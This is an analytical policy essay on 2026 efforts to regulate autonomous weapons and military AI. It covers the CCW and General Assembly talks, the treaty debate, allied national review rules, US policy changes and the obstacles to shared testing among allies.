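Support is broadest in the UN General Assembly, where states vote and none has a veto. Its resolution 80/57 called on the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states voted for a new resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC reads the new resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding, and a state gives up little by voting for one. The 70 parties that told the expert group they were ready to start negotiating are a better measure of commitment.

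The General Assembly has also addressed military AI more broadly, including the decision-support systems that the CCW leaves out. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia voted against resolutions on the subject in the First Committee. One of these, on the dangers of AI in the command of nuclear weapons, passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly later adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain, which ECDPM's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* describes as non-binding but politically significant.

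Talks in Geneva followed in 2026. Participants discussed measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but reached no consensus on any of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN members discuss AI military domain* (2026). Armies now use decision-support software on a much larger scale than autonomous weapons, so the software is probably the more urgent subject, and it is much further from an agreement.

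### The case for a treaty

Austria's main argument is that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. New Zealand adds that a binding instrument would create shared obligations and standards. Allied practice supports these arguments, since Norway and the United States already require different degrees of certainty about a target. Two officers in one coalition could therefore look at the same flag on the same lorry and reach different conclusions.

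September's deletions strengthen this argument. According to Brazil, the final text fails to recognise that IHL already bans weapons whose effects their users cannot anticipate or limit. The December draft stated this ban plainly. If governments that consider existing law sufficient will not repeat its prohibitions, a commander has reason to wonder what they think the law prohibits.

Supporters also want new rules. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people. They believe IHL permits such weapons and should not, so appeals to existing law do not answer their objection. In their view, even a weapon that recognised soldiers perfectly would be wrong, because no person would have decided to kill that particular soldier.

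Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots argued before the conference that states should act before these weapons become entrenched, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The CCW has done this once, in 1995, when its parties banned lasers designed to blind before any army had used them widely. But blinding lasers had little military value, while Russia and Ukraine already rely on drones that can finish an attack without a radio link, so some of the time for acting early has passed.

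The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). This is the least convincing argument for prohibition. Such groups do not join treaties, and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia navigated with a commercial computer module also used in civilian robots. A ban on transfers would help against groups that depend on a state for finished weapons, but it would not stop anyone from assembling their own.

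### The case that existing law is enough

Russia told the September meeting that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI and that it had seen no convincing argument for further restrictions. Le Poidevin reports that the United States takes a similar position and prefers something like guidelines, with support from India and Türkiye. A senior diplomat told her that the American view had hardened over the previous six months.

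The argument against a new treaty is stronger than its critics allow. An army that attacks with a weapon it cannot direct at a military target already breaks international humanitarian law, whatever guides the weapon. A new treaty would not change the conduct of an army that obeys this rule, and an army that ignores it would probably ignore the treaty too. The Minab school strike is a hard case for treaty supporters because a protocol on autonomous weapons would not have applied to it. If UN investigators are right, people approved the strike, and the attackers broke decades-old rules.

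Opponents of a ban also fear losing weapons that might spare civilians. Russia said that autonomous systems can reduce the harm of war, though the deaths in Zaporizhzhia undermine its credibility. India asked states not to stigmatise new technology or obstruct legitimate research. Trabucco and Heller also argue, with more evidence, that autonomous systems can reduce harm, comparing machines with tired and frightened gunners. A ban on anti-personnel systems would rule out the small drone in Wood's example, which is used inside an enemy headquarters, even if the lawful alternative were a bomb that would kill everyone in the building.

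Singapore does not oppose binding rules in principle, but it said that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable autonomous weapons stayed out. The mine ban treaty has been partly effective without some major military powers. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

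A treaty on autonomous weapons would also cause problems for allies if only some of them joined. If Belgium joined and the United States did not, a Belgian reviewer would have to refuse some systems that American forces brought to the same operation, as already happens with mines. The treaty would make rules more consistent among the allies that joined but increase the differences across the alliance.

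### What the dispute turns on

Most of the disagreement is about whether existing law is clear enough to apply. The United States says that IHL already provides the framework, but it weakened that position by telling the September meeting that states need more time to work out how the existing rules apply to autonomous weapons. That is close to Austria's complaint. The two governments differ on the remedy, and states can clarify a rule without a treaty.

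Switzerland said it preferred a treaty but was open to a mixture of binding and political provisions. A mixture would suit testing. States could put the prohibitions, which most need legal force, in a protocol, and keep the test methods in a technical document that experts revise, since a treaty that takes years to amend is too slow for a rule about retraining software. A government that refuses the protocol could still use the methods. India and the United States both offered to exchange information about how they apply the law, and requesting their test procedures would be a simple way to find out how serious those offers were.

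For shared testing, the content of the clauses therefore matters more than whether they are binding. A binding protocol that repeated the September text would require states to understand their weapons without specifying what evidence they need, and it would not address updates. Voluntary guidance with detailed clauses on test conditions, logs and modified systems would be far more useful to an Italian buyer or a Dutch legal reviewer. The expert group has until 2028 to write either one, and the American proposal for technical subgroups, whatever its motive, is the most likely way to get such guidance.

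## National differences and other obstacles among allies

Any guidance the expert group writes by 2028 will reach defence ministries that already have their own rules. Those rules differ in which systems they cover, who must approve those systems and how much outsiders can see. An ally that wants to rely on another's tests needs to know all of this, but published documents cover only part of it.

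### The rules a shared regime would have to join

The American rule on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, is one of the oldest. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon rewrote it in January 2023, expanding it from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense reported that the new version added a flowchart and a working group to help project teams, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. The directive is an internal order, so a defence secretary can change it without a vote in Congress.

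*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes who reviews an autonomous weapon. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both before formal development and before fielding. The under secretary for research must also approve it before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary for the urgent-need waiver.

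The directive calls for evidence that the weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should also finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator. Testers can measure both. But the directive exempts some weapons from senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases, semi-autonomous weapons with no mode designed for autonomous use, and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal force against equipment. It does not cover mines or cyber tools.

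Britain's rule is wider. JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024, covers AI across defence, including programs that rank targets as well as drones. Each main branch of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. Project teams rate a system's ethical risk, and a higher risk needs a more senior person to accept it, up to ministers. Military lawyers review weapons separately under Article 36.

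In 2019, Australia described its approach to control over weapons to the CCW's expert group as a "system of control", applied in stages rather than decided by a single committee. The stages begin with the law and the weapon's design, continue through testing, legal review, operator training and the limits a commander sets for a mission, and end with an evaluation after the attack. On this view, the stages together keep a weapon under human control, even if nobody supervises each shot.

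France draws the line in a different place from the other three. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee advised against fully autonomous lethal weapons, by which it meant weapons that can change their own operating rules and act without commanders assessing the situation. It accepted weapons that choose targets within limits a commander has set. The lorry-hunting drone is therefore an autonomous weapon under the US definition but not a fully autonomous one under the French definition.

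| | Who approves | What must be tested | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Three senior officials, twice; the deputy secretary can waive the review | Weapons, in realistic conditions against an adapting enemy, and again after substantial changes | The directive, but not the senior reviews |
| United Kingdom | People whose rank rises with the rated risk, up to ministers | AI systems of all kinds, throughout their lives | The policy, but not individual assessments |
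| Australia | Different officials at each stage from design to use | Weapons before the forces accept them, and operators before deployment | A description of the system, but not individual reviews |
| France | The defence ministry, which its ethics committee advises | Weapons, by the state's armaments agency, before the forces accept them | The committee's opinion, but not individual reviews |

The European Union's AI Act does not harmonise national rules on military AI, because Article 2 excludes AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security remains each member state's responsibility and that international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. Because the exclusion depends on purpose, military software comes under the Act if a police force later uses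 it. A firm that sells the same recognition program to an army and a port authority may have to provide documents about the civilian version that the Act does not require for the military one. The army can still require the same documents in its contract.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

American policy changed faster than any other ally's in 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that in January Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, the manual that tells staffs how to choose and strike targets. Under the new text, AI is expected to start actions that people then monitor.

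That doctrine fits badly with Directive 3000.09, which regulates weapon systems. If one program proposes a target, another assigns an aircraft and a third drafts the order, none needs senior review because none is a weapon. Together, though, they may do most of what an autonomous weapon does. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out that it is unclear where such chains of AI agents fall in the directive's categories.

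#### The June memorandum

On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year. It also ordered, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI used in national security and a plan that includes a national AI test range. The memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Three months later, American diplomats reportedly helped to remove the word "reliable" from the CCW text. The Pentagon evidently accepts the word in domestic policy, so the objection was probably to an international rule based on it.

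The memorandum also rescinded its 2024 predecessor and the accompanying guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses an arrangement that places accountability in the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. An ally may therefore have no independent American body to ask for an opinion on a system.

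The 90 days ended on 3 September, and by early December there was no public sign that Hegseth had issued the updated directive. Just Security had described the update as pending on 24 July. The Pentagon may have finished it without publishing it. If so, Congress would know, because the 2024 defence act requires the department to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Allies have no right to such a briefing and can plan only around the 2023 text.

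#### The defence bill

Congress may put some of these rules into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but defines it in more detail. According to Liang, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The committee says the draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law and create a central store of incident reports. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

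An ally would most want logs of target selection and a record of near misses from the United States. The draft would require the Pentagon to collect both but let it decide whether to share them.

The House of Representatives passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and leaves most of the content to the department. But it goes further than the directive in requiring guidelines for systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, including the development of targets (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). That would cover decision-support software such as Maven. Neither version was law in late November, when negotiators were still working on a joint text, according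 to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

### Obstacles to a shared regime

#### Unequal treaty duties

Allies disagree about weapons partly because they have signed different treaties. Besides Additional Protocol I and the ban on anti-personnel mines, they are divided over the 2008 ban on cluster munitions, which Britain, France and Germany have joined and the United States has not. Countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights can also be taken to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2009 a German colonel in Afghanistan ordered an air strike near Kunduz, and American aircraft carried it out. Relatives of the dead took Germany to the court, which held in 2021 that Germany had a duty to investigate and had done so adequately. A German officer may therefore need an ally's test logs for a court that American officers never face,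 and the ally may hesitate to supply them for use there.

These differences prevent allies from reaching a single legal verdict, but they are much less of an obstacle to agreeing on the facts. Treaties can explain why Belgium refuses a weapon that the United States accepts, but not why the two would disagree over whether a drone flagged 11 of 200 ambulances.

Allies need to address the fear of courts separately, because no state will share files that might be used against it without some control over their use. They could agree in advance which kinds of records judges may see and under what secrecy rules, so that the question does not first arise in a German court after a strike.

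#### Different words for human control

The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the United Kingdom for "context-appropriate human involvement", and many other governments for "meaningful human control". American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that their phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the situation. That is reasonable, since a gun defending a ship has seconds to fire and a bomber crew may have hours. But flexible wording also helps those who want to avoid firm commitments. Tsotniashvili, an expert, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

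Whether a weapon needs review at all can depend on vague wording. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the individual targets or the "specific target group". Just Security describes a hypothetical in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

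Tanks moving at 30 kilometres an hour can be 10 kilometres away in any direction after 20 minutes. The operator chose one formation at one place, but the swarm would have to search a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may contain civilian vehicles the operator has not looked at.

Allies could avoid much of this argument by describing each use of a weapon in the same plain terms:

- whether a person picks each target, a group, or only a type of target;
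- the largest area and longest time the weapon may search;
- the largest number of attacks it may make before someone renews its permission;
- whether an operator sees the target before the strike, and how many seconds remain to stop it.

A British and an American officer can fill in this form identically while their ministries keep their own phrases. The form does not settle whether 314 square kilometres is too much, and some governments will say it is, but they would at least be arguing about the same number.

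#### Secrecy about tests and failures

A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review process under Directive 3000.09 "with regard to any particular weapon system" (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Fear of helping an enemy hinders sharing, and so do intelligence rules, because a state that receives secret information usually needs the originator's consent before passing it on. If five allies pool their results, they may need consent from every contributor before sharing them with a sixth.

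The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal departments for Congress, has published useful information about the risks of military AI without revealing details of any weapon. In its survey, six of ten officials responsible for Pentagon AI projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

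American law also contains a small precedent for openness. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive. The notice must be unclassified, with secret details in an annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length. The Pentagon could send the same notice to an ally whose troops will fight beside the weapon. Basumallik and colleagues found that the Pentagon does not have to send a new notice when it extends a waiver beyond the expected date, a gap that allies would want to close.

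#### Reliance on American software

NATO and several allies buy AI from American firms. The June memorandum orders American agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval, but it gives allied governments no such assurance. It also tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policy, with exceptions of at most a year. An ally could therefore spend months testing a model and then find that it was being removed from the American systems the ally had to work with.

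Even American forces struggle to get what they need from suppliers, and a small foreign buyer should expect to get less. The Senate committee wants contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, and both versions of the bill would make it easier for the armed services to repair their own equipment. The chairman of the House committee doubted in November that major repair reforms would survive the negotiations.

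Allies that buy elsewhere would have to accept lower quality. In the *WARBENCH* tests, the best model with openly available weights, which an army can run without its maker's help, proposed lawful plans about ten percentage points less often than the best commercial one. Allies may do better to keep the American product and negotiate together for a fixed version that changes only with their consent, the right to run their own tests, and access to the logs. A shared set of tests would also make it easier to change suppliers, because allies could run the same tests on every candidate in the same week.

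#### Pressure for speed

On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command that would build and supply drones and robots for all the services. He told junior officers and enlisted troops that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is to begin work by 1 October 2027. The memo's milestones cover career paths, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not testing.

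There is a serious case for fielding counter-drone weapons quickly. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, and both sides keep changing their jamming and tactics. A counter-drone gun fielded after a year of faultless trials may face drones it wasn't designed to stop, and soldiers will have died in the meantime. Under the American counter-drone memo, commanders are to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov. This is the right approach, provided someone has measured the risk of using the system.

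Allies that accept American test results could be relying on an office with more work and far less money. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's independent test office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. Liang reports that the Pentagon's own budget request would cut that office's funds by two thirds.

Shared testing can save time. A range that runs 100 trials a day needs 30 days for 3,000 trials, but five such ranges testing the same version at once need six days. Meetings about methods would take up some of the time saved, especially at first, so allies should agree on the methods before the next emergency.

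#### Too few testers

Many armies lack the staff to test and review military AI. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, but its responsible-AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and auditors reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest. Three of the ten officials the auditors surveyed did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it entered service. A country with a few thousand soldiers cannot be expected to run red teams, test ranges and a panel of weapons lawyers when even the Pentagon, with the largest military budget in the world, is this short of staff.

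Small states do not need to run every kind of test themselves. Latvia runs some of NATO's busiest drone trials because it chose one subject and has the space and the motive. Other states could specialise in Arctic conditions or ships, and they would all share their results. However, a small state that relies on its allies' results could lose the ability to judge them. It should keep at least a few people who can read an evidence file, notice that a drone was never flown in fog, for example, and ask for those trials. Employing five such people costs much less than running a test range. They could train on postings at an ally's site, which existing test agreements allow in some cases.

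Governments under threat tend to spend money on weapons rather than on testers. States that sell AI to smaller allies could include the cost of independent trials in the price, as they do with training.

#### Rivals who accept no limits

The June memorandum states that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Russia has come closest to full autonomy with its V2U drone, which it develops without Western ethical or regulatory limits. On this argument, extra testing gives the enemy more time, and publishing thresholds reveals weaknesses it can exploit. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the A Coruña text, so each can cite the other's position to justify its own.

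The argument is a serious objection to limits on use. If allies gave up drones that target soldiers and Russia kept them, allied troops would suffer the consequences. The argument is much weaker against testing, because an army wants its weapons to hit the enemy regardless of the law. Even apart from the legal problem, Ally B in the earlier example would have wasted 49 of its 68 drones on civilian lorries, and the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia did not reach its target either.

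The rules that protect civilians do not depend on reciprocity, so a state must follow them even when its enemy does not. The law of treaties expressly keeps humanitarian protections in force after the other side has broken them. A rival's conduct may justify faster trials or more secrecy, but not an attack that the state's own commanders expect to cause excessive harm to civilians.

### Fighting together under different rules

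Allies may not need to resolve these differences. They have fought together for decades under different treaties, and have usually managed. During the 1999 Kosovo campaign, allied governments vetoed some proposed targets and the bombing continued. In 2003, Australian fighter pilots in Iraq reportedly broke off about 40 bombing runs because their own rules did not permit the strikes. An article of the cluster munitions treaty lets members join operations with states that still use the weapons, but members may not use them, or request them when the choice of munition is theirs alone.

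In coalition headquarters, each country has an officer, often called the red-card holder, who can refuse a mission on its behalf. This way, no government has to change its law, explain its reasons or accept another's tests. Defence ministers have good reason to want this veto, because they answer to voters for strikes. A common rule might also be worse than several. The United States would probably stay out if the rule followed the strictest ally, and some European parliaments would refuse to take part if it followed the loosest.

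This is persuasive about legal decisions, but the arrangement also worked because people made decisions slowly enough for others to object. A red-card holder who sees twenty proposed targets a day can ask about each. At 1,000 targets a day, each coalition country would need eleven officers working full shifts to spend even five minutes on each target. If the software also assigns the aircraft, the officer may not see a mission until the aircraft has left.

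Pilots can remember their country's restrictions, but software needs a setting for each one, which makes testing harder. If allies differ on three yes-or-no questions, such as whether a system may attack vehicles at night, there are eight possible configurations. Because a result for one configuration may not hold for another, testers would need eight times as many trials. Without a shared record of who uses which settings, no ally can tell whether another's good result applies to its own system.

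Different rules also spread the danger unevenly. In Afghanistan, some governments kept their troops out of the most violent provinces or restricted what they could do there. Countries without such limits took more of the casualties, and in 2008 Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, warned of a two-tier alliance. With AI, the more cautious allies could face more of the danger. The ally with the fewest restrictions would supply most of the targets, and the others would fly missions based on lists they could not check, as the Dutch did at Hawija.

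Allies could measure how much these differences would hinder them before a war. At the next NATO targeting exercise, the organisers could give each national staff the same 200 proposed targets, including a few hospitals and some vehicles whose status is doubtful, and record which targets each staff refuses, why, and how long it takes to decide. If two countries refuse the same target for different legal reasons, their treaties differ and they can plan around that. If one refuses because it doesn't know the software's error rate, another ally may already have that data.
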